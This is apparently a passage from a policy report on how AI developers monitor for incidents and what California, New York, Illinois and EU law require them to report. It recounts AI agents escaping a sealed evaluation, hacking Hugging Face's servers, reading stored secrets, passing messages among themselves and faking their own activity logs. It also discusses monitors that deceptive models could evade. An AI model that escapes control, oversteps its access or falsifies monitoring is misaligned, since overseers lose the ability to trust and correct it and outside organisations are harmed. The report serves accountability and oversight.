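Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100 million runs, and in 100 of them an agent does something the developer ought to know about. The monitor detects 90% of these events, so it raises 90 true alerts. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless runs. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of the runs correctly.

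Changing the settings of the monitor changes the result a great deal:

| Events detected | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

In the second row, the developer has made the monitor more sensitive, so it finds nine more events but also raises 900,000 more false alerts. The third row shows how much the developer gains by reducing false positives, though a monitor that accurate may not exist for the behaviour being monitored.

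This is why developers use the slower second review. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alerts in the first row and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 1,000 false alerts and 81 true ones, so about one case in 13 is real. If a person needs half an hour for each case, reviewing them all takes about 540 hours. But the developer has now missed 19 of the 100 events, including nine that its first monitor had found.

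At five minutes each, reviewing 100,000 alerts takes more than 8,000 hours. Four or five full-time reviewers could check them all without that second step if the 100 million runs are spread over a year, but the developer would need over 1,000 reviewers every day if that many runs happen daily.

If developers had to report every alert, the regulator would have to sort through the same alerts with less information, since it wouldn't have the full logs or know what the agents had been told to do. The rule would also give developers a reason to make their monitors less sensitive, because each alert would create paperwork and might attract an investigation. A better rule would separate recording from reporting. The developer would log every alert, decide within a fixed time whether it was real, write down the reason, and report the events that met the reporting trigger. An inspector could later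 sample the dismissed alerts and check whether the developer was right to dismiss them.

Without the time limit on the decision, a developer could avoid its reporting deadline by leaving alerts unsorted and saying that it had not yet discovered an incident.

In practice, a developer sees only the alerts and doesn't know that there were 100 events. If it confirms 81 events, it can't tell from that number alone whether it missed 19 or 1,900. To estimate the detection rate, it has to test the monitor on cases where it already knows whether an event occurred.

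### What eleven developers have published

Developers' own policies give some idea of what they already do. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety and security frameworks of eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. For each practice, they recorded whether each company described it explicitly, mentioned it vaguely or did not mention it.

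| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for outside reports | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs back to a model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

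The companies are most explicit about bug bounties, a practice from computer security in which outsiders do much of the searching for problems. They are less clear about what they do themselves. All eleven refer to monitoring outputs, but five don't explain how. OpenAI's framework mentions a plan for monitoring and incident response but gives no operational details. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA describe a way to trace an output back to the model that produced it.

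Some policies are more specific. xAI's policy describes real-time monitoring that triggers alerts when activity crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind may add automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought if tests show that the model could reason well enough to undermine human control. Anthropic gives employees three channels for safety concerns, including an anonymous one.

The survey covers what companies have published, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that this doesn't reflect everything the companies do internally. For example, the survey found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic has published a study of 1.5 million conversations with its models. A company can also describe a practice well and carry it out badly. The table is therefore most useful as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to, which is very little for several of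 these practices.

### Targets and records that an inspector could check

Sidhu and colleagues propose that monitoring should be continuous, calibrated, traceable and inclusive of impact, and that it should protect privacy by default. They turn these five principles into 20 guidelines, drawing on international standards, EU rules and earlier research. Some guidelines are so general that nearly any developer could claim to follow them, but others are specific enough for an inspector to check.

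One of these would have developers set targets for the average time between the start of an incident and its detection. Riskier systems would have shorter targets, and missing a target would have consequences, such as an external audit. The targets would make slow detection visible, but missing an incident entirely can lower a developer's average. Suppose a developer has ten incidents, finds nine of them after a day each and finds the tenth after 50 days. Its average is 5.9 days. If it had never found the tenth, its average would have been one day. Sidhu and colleagues recognise that developers should also reduce the number of incidents they miss, but a regulator that used only the average would reward developers for missing the incidents that are hardest to detect.

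The guidelines on calibration would have developers set tolerances for false alarms and missed events, and count both kinds of error. A developer can count missed events only if it learns of them in some other way, such as from users or tests. Developers would also reset their thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after any major change, such as a new model version. They could still group or filter alerts to reduce the workload, provided this doesn't hide the most severe categories or new types of anomaly. That condition would be valuable because an overworked team will be tempted to silence the most frequent alerts.

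To make incidents traceable, developers would record inputs, outputs, the model version and its settings. They would also keep a dated log of changes, including model updates, further training, changes to safety filters, new access to tools and approvals for release. In the travel example, these records let staff connect 300 purchases to one update. The guidelines also cover organisational changes, such as new operating procedures or a change in who is responsible for oversight. OpenAI's difficulties in July arose partly because one team did not know what another had seen, which a model's own logs would not have shown.

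Records should also be tamper-evident, so that any alteration leaves a trace. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone later changes an entry, the codes that follow no longer match. Sidhu and colleagues also propose limiting access to the logs by role and recording who opens them. These measures protect the evidence from an agent that can reach the logs and from an employee who wants to remove an embarrassing entry.

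A developer that detects an incident would record how many people or systems it affected, how often it happened, how long it lasted and how severe it was. For harms that build up slowly and have no exact start date, the developer would note that the timing is imprecise, because a regulator that later wants to combine many small incidents will need to know which dates are estimates.

The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that developers who follow them detect more incidents. They also let each developer choose the important numbers, its detection target and its tolerance for errors, so a developer with low ambitions could meet every guideline. A regulator could adopt the guidelines on records almost as they stand, because a change log is either complete or incomplete. But it would have to set minimum values for the targets, or at least require developers to publish and justify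 their own.

### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

The fullest record of what a model did would contain every conversation and action. For a chatbot, this would include what people said about their medical worries, legal problems and relationships. The record would also be an attractive target for thieves and for anyone with the power to demand it.

Sidhu and colleagues want developers to collect only the data they need to detect and document incidents, to avoid sensitive categories such as health data unless essential, and to replace or remove identifying details where feasible. They concede that this conflicts with traceability, because details that identify a person may also explain the incident. It is also hard to know in advance which data will matter. Microsoft likewise tells organisations they will have to reconcile privacy-protective logging defaults with other needs.

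Replacing users' names with codes does not always make monitoring data anonymous. Someone who writes about their job, town and divorce may still be easy to recognise. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. They therefore recommend that developers assess this risk regularly and document where monitoring data goes, for what purpose and for how long.

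A regulator can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different data. A developer could keep basic facts, such as the time, the model version, the tools used and the result of each check, for a year or more, because they reveal relatively little about a person. It could delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner, unless an alert or a complaint led it to preserve a particular one. If a type of harm came to light after six months, however, the developer would know which model was running but would no longer have most of the conversations. That loss would be serious for slow psychological harm, where the content matters most. A developer could keep a small, well-protected random sample of conversations for longer, with users' consent or another lawful basis, so that researchers could at least estimate how common the harm had been.

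Complete logging conflicts much less with privacy in training and testing. An agent that works on an artificial task in a sealed environment has no users whose privacy is at stake, so a regulator could require complete logs there without recording anyone's private conversations. The exception is an agent that escapes the environment and reads other people's data. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, and a complete log of what such an agent reads may contain those secrets. The developer would then have to protect the log at least as carefully as the systems the secrets came from.

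### Activity that the developer cannot see

A developer can log only what passes through its own systems. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of apps built on a model, and that nobody sees all of them. If a company builds a tutoring app on a general-purpose model, the model's developer may see the questions and answers but not the student's age, the parents' complaints or what the student did next. Some business customers also arrange for the developer to keep no copies of their requests, which rules out most later analysis.

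Developers have the least visibility into how open-weight models are used, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model. The developer then receives no inputs, outputs or alerts, and often doesn't know who is using it. Hugging Face ran such a model on its own machines to investigate the July break-in, which had the advantage of keeping the evidence in-house. That use was legitimate, but the model's developer would have seen just as little if the attacker had been using it.

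It makes no sense to require such a developer to log every run, but it can still be required to look for incidents outside its own systems. Several methods in Measure 3.5 work without access to users' conversations, such as watching software repositories and public forums, running a channel for reports and paying outsiders who find flaws. These methods could reveal that people are sharing a modified version of the developer's model for fraud, but probably not how many victims there were. NVIDIA's policy describes watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output that let others identify its source. Watermarks can help to attribute a text or image, but only after someone has found it and suspected a problem.

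Whoever runs the model usually has the better evidence. Under the AI Act, this is often the deployer, which must keep the logs of a high-risk system and tell the provider what it finds. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could have similar duties, although it would face the same privacy limits as a developer. Someone who runs a model on their home computer will not keep logs for a regulator, so the authorities will have to depend on victims, police and researchers to notice harm from that kind of use. Sidhu and colleagues treat the division of monitoring duties among these parties as an open problem.

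## What current laws oblige developers to report

Once a developer has found and recorded an event, it has to work out whether any law requires a report. The most important laws for developers of highly capable models are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's reporting duty already applies, and New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027. The EU has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and has postponed its rules on the latter.

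The American laws cover unreleased models, but they mostly apply only after someone has died or been injured. The EU's list of harms is longer, but its rules may not cover a model still in testing. In the Hugging Face incident, an unreleased model did most of the damage and nobody was injured, so neither approach fits it well.

### California's four categories

SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The enacted text, in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves several other duties for *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, but the reporting duty has no revenue threshold.

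A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that occurs when a "catastrophic risk", a term with its own long definition, becomes real.
3. A "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes a death or a physical injury.
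4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques" on its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the manner must be one that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category doesn't require actual harm. Summaries of the law disagree about this, perhaps because the bill changed late. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", so a summary based on an earlier draft would overstate the duty. Under the final text, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft to California only if it leads to a death or injury, and by then the developer may not know who has the copy.

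A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
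- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

The second category applies only when such a risk has materialized, so on the most natural reading the actual harm must pass the same threshold. Suppose a user follows a model's expert advice, makes a chemical weapon and kills or seriously injures 30 people. The second category would not apply, because 30 is below the threshold. The third would not apply either, because the developer never lost control of the model, which only answered the user's questions. The developer would therefore have no duty to report one of the worst misuses of AI so far. But it would have to report an incident in which an agent escaped its operator's control and disrupted a clinic,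 injuring one patient.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, although Fischer and Presta describe it as covering any accident that poses such a risk. A dangerous event that fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident doesn't trigger either deadline.

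### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final amendment brought the law closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template. New York and Illinois both copied California's four categories and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

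The laws differ mainly in what starts the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The act doesn't specify which applies if the two are weeks apart, so a developer could argue for the later one and postpone its deadline by continuing to investigate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this problem by starting the deadline only when the developer learns such facts.

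Even the Illinois version does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If two teams each know only part of the facts, as happened at OpenAI, a court might have to decide whether the company has learned them.

New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can also make rules, a power Arnold and Llerena wanted legislatures to grant, and could use them to explain what "reasonable belief" means. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

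Both laws allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue would have to report incidents but would face no penalty under those clauses if it didn't.

All three states let a developer comply by following a federal rule or guidance document that the state has designated as at least equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois will designate only rules that also require independent audits. These provisions could eventually spare developers from reporting the same event several times, but they will have little effect until there is a federal reporting scheme to designate.

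### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" once, in Article 3(49), and builds two reporting duties on it. As Freshfields, a law firm, sets out the definition, an incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
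- serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of these outcomes is enough to meet the EU definition, and most have a far lower threshold than California's. A single case of serious illness would count, for example. But the list has no equivalent of California's fourth category, so the definition does not cover a model that deceives its developer with no further consequences.

**General-purpose models.** Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but The Next Web reports that signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice have five days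 to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a cross-border breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first. Reports go to the market surveillance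 authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission.

Unlike the American laws, Article 73 can start the reporting period before the provider knows of an incident, because the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of it. The words "where applicable" leave some doubt about when the deployer's knowledge counts. If a bank notices a serious failure in its credit-scoring system and waits two weeks to tell the provider, the provider might have only a day left to report. Providers therefore have good reason to require prompt notice from deployers in their contracts.

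In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and invited comments until 7 November. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August of that year. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

The draft would narrow the meaning of an infringement of fundamental rights, one of the phrases that developers find hardest to test. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that an infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale. Assessments of property damage would take into account the economic impact, the cultural significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent. These limits should prevent large numbers of minor reports, though developers would still have to decide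 what counts as significant and as large scale. Freshfields points out that the draft does not address the duty in Article 55, so OpenAI or Anthropic could apply it to their general-purpose models only by analogy.

### When the EU's high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. According to the National Law Review, the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products.

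The delay's effect on Article 73 is less clear. Data Protection Report describes the delay as covering the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 73 binds only providers of such systems, so in practice it should be delayed too, as should the monitoring plans in Article 72. However, a widely used online copy of the Act still gives 2 August 2026 as Article 73's start date. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious provider would already be ready to report. The delay concerns high-risk systems, so it does not affect the Article 55 duty for general-purpose models.

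### The laws compared

| Law | Who must report | Which events, and whether harm is necessary | Deadline | Main recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four categories, of which three need harm | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
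| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | The same four | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which need a listed harm or a rights infringement | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice adds limits such as 5 or 15 days | AI Office | Already applies |
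| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same as Article 55 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, if it moves with the other high-risk rules |

The three state laws also share the 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

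### Hugging Face under California law

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The text of SB 53 shows why the Hugging Face incident did not clearly meet it.

SB 53 would cover OpenAI's research model even though OpenAI never released it, provided that its training used enough computing power. The reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of its model. The agents' conduct also fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But there is no sign that anyone died or was injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The private code the agents took counts as property, since SB 53 includes intangible property, but the damage would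 have had to exceed $1 billion for the second category to apply.

It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. OpenAI would have only a weak argument that the exception for evaluations applies. Although all this happened during an evaluation, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

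A better defence is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into a software platform to find the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people. But a model that can take control of a company's servers while hiding its actions might do the same to a hospital or an electricity network. The statute gives no method for choosing between these arguments, and the developer is the first to decide. Arnold and Llerena think that whether a government receives a report should not depend on this kind of contested finding.

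If the fourth category did apply, the reporting deadlines would depend on the date of discovery. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that OpenAI says it learned of the issue only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. A regulator might instead argue that the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI enough facts for a reasonable belief, which would have put New York's deadline on 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI told the public. That argument would depend on what staff could see at the time, because an unauthorised message board alone doesn't prove deception, let alone a catastrophic risk.

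### Hugging Face under EU law

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI was obliged to report it only if the Act covered the model and the harm was of a kind the Act requires developers to report.

The Next Web explains that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. According to MLex (2026), a legal news service, this exemption does not cover real-world testing, and it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed environment. OpenAI's agents ended up on Hugging Face's live servers, although OpenAI did not intend to test them there. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the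 EU should update the Act to cover this situation.

OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of the hacking. That model was on the market, so the company could not avoid the question of harm by pointing to the research model.

Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Harm to property is probably the most promising ground for a duty to report, because responding to a break-in across dozens of servers costs money. Among the factors in the draft Article 73 guidance, economic impact would support calling the harm serious, but permanence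 might not, because a company can rebuild servers and replace credentials.

The European Commission states in its guidance on general-purpose models that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice seems to rest on the same view, since it sets a deadline for reporting them. But the guidance isn't binding, and the AI Act's definition lists four outcomes without mentioning cybersecurity. A court could decide, despite the guidance, that a breach is reportable only when it leads to one of those outcomes.

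OpenAI had practical reasons to report whether or not the law required it. It has signed the full Code, and the office that would judge its compliance had already published its reading of the law. OpenAI's later report on the German wiki that its agents took over fits this explanation. Nothing was stolen from the wiki, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and The Next Web found that no one had explained which obligation OpenAI was fulfilling. A company that was under less public pressure, or that had not signed the Code, might well have reported neither event.

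### Federal law and other countries

The United States has no general federal reporting duty for AI developers, but some older laws can apply. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and healthcare and finance have their own federal rules. None of these laws covers how an AI model behaves, so a company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

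By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies were taking precautions against harm. The reporting bill would come closer to covering the Hugging Face incident than any current state law, because it would require reports even when no one had been injured.

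In two other cases from 2026, companies were slow to disclose incidents when no rule clearly applied. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

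SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident involving its model, even when someone else is running the model. In the Gemini case, Google would have had to report if the hacking had injured someone. But its deadline would have started only when it discovered the incident, and SB 53 does not oblige the laboratory to tell Google.

Australia's September 2026 consultation has not yet created a reporting duty for developers there. China has a reporting mandate that is older than those of the American states.

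### What these laws require developers to monitor

None of the four laws lists a signal that developers must watch for. The state laws come closest by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer can meet this requirement with a fairly general description. New York and Illinois can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises detailed monitoring takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The EU's Article 72 and the Code's Measure 3.5 require more active monitoring, but they also let the developer choose the signals.

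Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents as large ones but don't need a framework. In Illinois, the reporting duty begins in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until January 2028, so for a year they will have to report incidents without having to explain how they would find them.

The reporting deadlines do little to make up for this. "Discovering" an incident and "learning facts" about one both describe what a developer actually knows, and the state laws don't say that a developer is responsible for what it should have known. The problem is worst for the fourth category. If a model successfully deceives its developer's monitors, the developer has nothing to report. It learns of the deception only if the model makes a mistake or evidence comes from somewhere else, such as a second monitor or a victim.

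Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident directly to the authorities in all three states. Hugging Face could have done this after its break-in, but people filing the form are asked to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible. Illinois also requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the message board before July through such a channel. However, the channel covers only violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and an employee who saw agents leaving each other messages in May might not have thought the behavior fit either category.

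## Reporting near misses and danger signs before harm occurs

A duty to report only after harm occurs works fairly well when the company that sees the danger also sees the injury, as airlines usually do. Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers often don't see the injury, because they can't see what users later do with a model's help.

Waiting for harm before reporting also uses up the time to prevent it. Ortega points out that US laboratories must report within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment, and that nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2003 Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first recorded SARS case and contained the outbreak within 11 weeks.

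Some harm can't be undone at all. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer can't recall the copies.

### The WHO's list of diseases

The International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007, combine a short list with a general test. The treaty's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* lists four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A country that finds even one case of any of these must notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

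Other events, including those with unknown causes, require notification if at least two of four criteria are met: the public health impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently countries apply these rules. The offices responsible for notification in 142 countries judged ten invented events. Between 76% and 91% of the offices agreed with an expert panel on each of the five events it considered notifiable, but only 42% to 60% agreed on each of the four it considered not notifiable. Almost two-thirds of the offices broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once. Agreement was highest when the implications were obvious, which supports listing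 the obvious cases by name. But only one of the ten events, a case of polio, was on the list, so the study can't show how much more reliable a list is than a test.

A list doesn't remove the reluctance to report. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) found that 89% of the offices considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices first. More than a quarter worried that contacting the WHO early would attract unnecessary media attention. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had once decided against notifying the WHO, and one reason given was "maybe fear of its impact".

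### Which AI events could go on such a list

A disease can go on a list because a laboratory can confirm a case. An AI event needs some equivalent check that staff can make with the records they hold. One occurrence should also be serious enough to justify a response from outside the company, and an early report should give someone something useful to do. Four kinds of event come close to meeting these conditions:

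| Event | Why one case is enough | How staff could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains the weights of a highly capable model | Nobody can recall the copies or enforce the developer's safeguards on them | Access and transfer records |
| A model gives a user substantive help with a mass-casualty weapon | The developer can't see what the user does next, but the police may be able to | A specialist reads the conversation |
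| An agent gains access to another organisation's system outside the scope of its task | The organisation may not know, and can still protect itself | Network records compared with the agent's instructions |
| An agent disables or falsifies the monitoring that covers it | The developer can no longer trust its record of what else the agent did | A separate copy of the logs |

Theft of model weights is the strongest entry on the list because identifying it takes the least judgement. Help with weapons is at least as dangerous but harder to define, since two specialists could disagree about what counts as "substantive" help. A regulator could ask whether the model's answer went clearly beyond what the user could easily have found elsewhere. A mistaken report might expose a student or novelist to a police investigation.

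The third entry would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in by the time its staff found the stolen credentials, without anyone having to estimate the damage. The fourth resembles California's category for models that deceive their developers, but it requires no proof of a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would therefore cover some trivial events, such as an agent deleting a log file to free up disk space, unless the regulator limited it to logs that the developer relies on for safety.

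The list would also need a general test for dangers nobody has thought to name. The WHO study suggests that companies would often disagree about how to apply that test.

### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, describes the stages that come before harm. The first is a *hazard*, such as a weakness that lets users persuade a model to comply with dangerous requests. The hazard becomes a *situation* once the system is exposed to the outside world, for example when the developer releases the model. If a user then obtains instructions for a weapon but the police intervene, that is a *near miss*. If the user carries out an attack, it is a *harm event*. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA treat them separately.

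In this example, the developer's logs look the same whether or not the police intervene, so the developer can't tell whether a trigger that depends on police intervention has been met.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system must make. The last column below shows how their findings apply to near misses.

| Choice | Options | What suits near misses |
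|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, government bodies | Several kinds of reporter, and a recipient that doesn't punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Any, since one event can belong to several types |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses, perhaps with hazards |
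| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Usually confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing the lessons |

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Reports required by an always-notify list would more naturally go to a regulator, so they may need a separate system from the one that collects ordinary near misses.

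### How common near misses are

One reason to collect near misses is that they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events.

That estimate is less reliable than it looks. It comes from *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's 2001 review of patient safety research, which gives a range of 3 to 300. The range covers both errors that somebody caught and errors that did no harm through luck. Wald and Shojania took it from Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, which cites three older papers. Barach and Small warn that studies in this field cover different populations and often define and count events differently.

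In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich proposed that 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries occur for every major injury in industry. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele found that Heinrich had revised the ratio in later editions without explanation, and that the original files do not exist.

Other counts in healthcare vary even more. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near misses for every serious accident, but staff at one hospital reported 1,300 adverse events and 1,263 near misses around surgery, according to *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*. The results depend heavily on how incidents are found. *How safe is prehospital care?*, a review of ambulance and similar services, found that a median of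 54.6% of incidents in reporting systems involved harm, compared with 6.5% in studies that searched patient records. People seem to report mostly the events that hurt someone.

None of these ratios can be applied to AI. A developer whose agents carry out millions of runs could have thousands of near misses for each harm event, or very few, depending on how it defines a near miss. Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow the pattern of other industries.

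*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, describes a basic premise of near-miss reporting systems: many near misses usually come before a major event, and both have the same causes. There is some evidence that minor events give warning of serious harm. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) used data from more than 25,000 workplaces, and its lead author explained in ISHN's *The safety triangle* that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death in the same mine.

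Something similar could well be true of AI agents, because every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. It is less likely to be true of deliberate misuse, because a skilled attacker who succeeds may have little in common with the many amateurs the safeguards stopped.

### Test results and incidents

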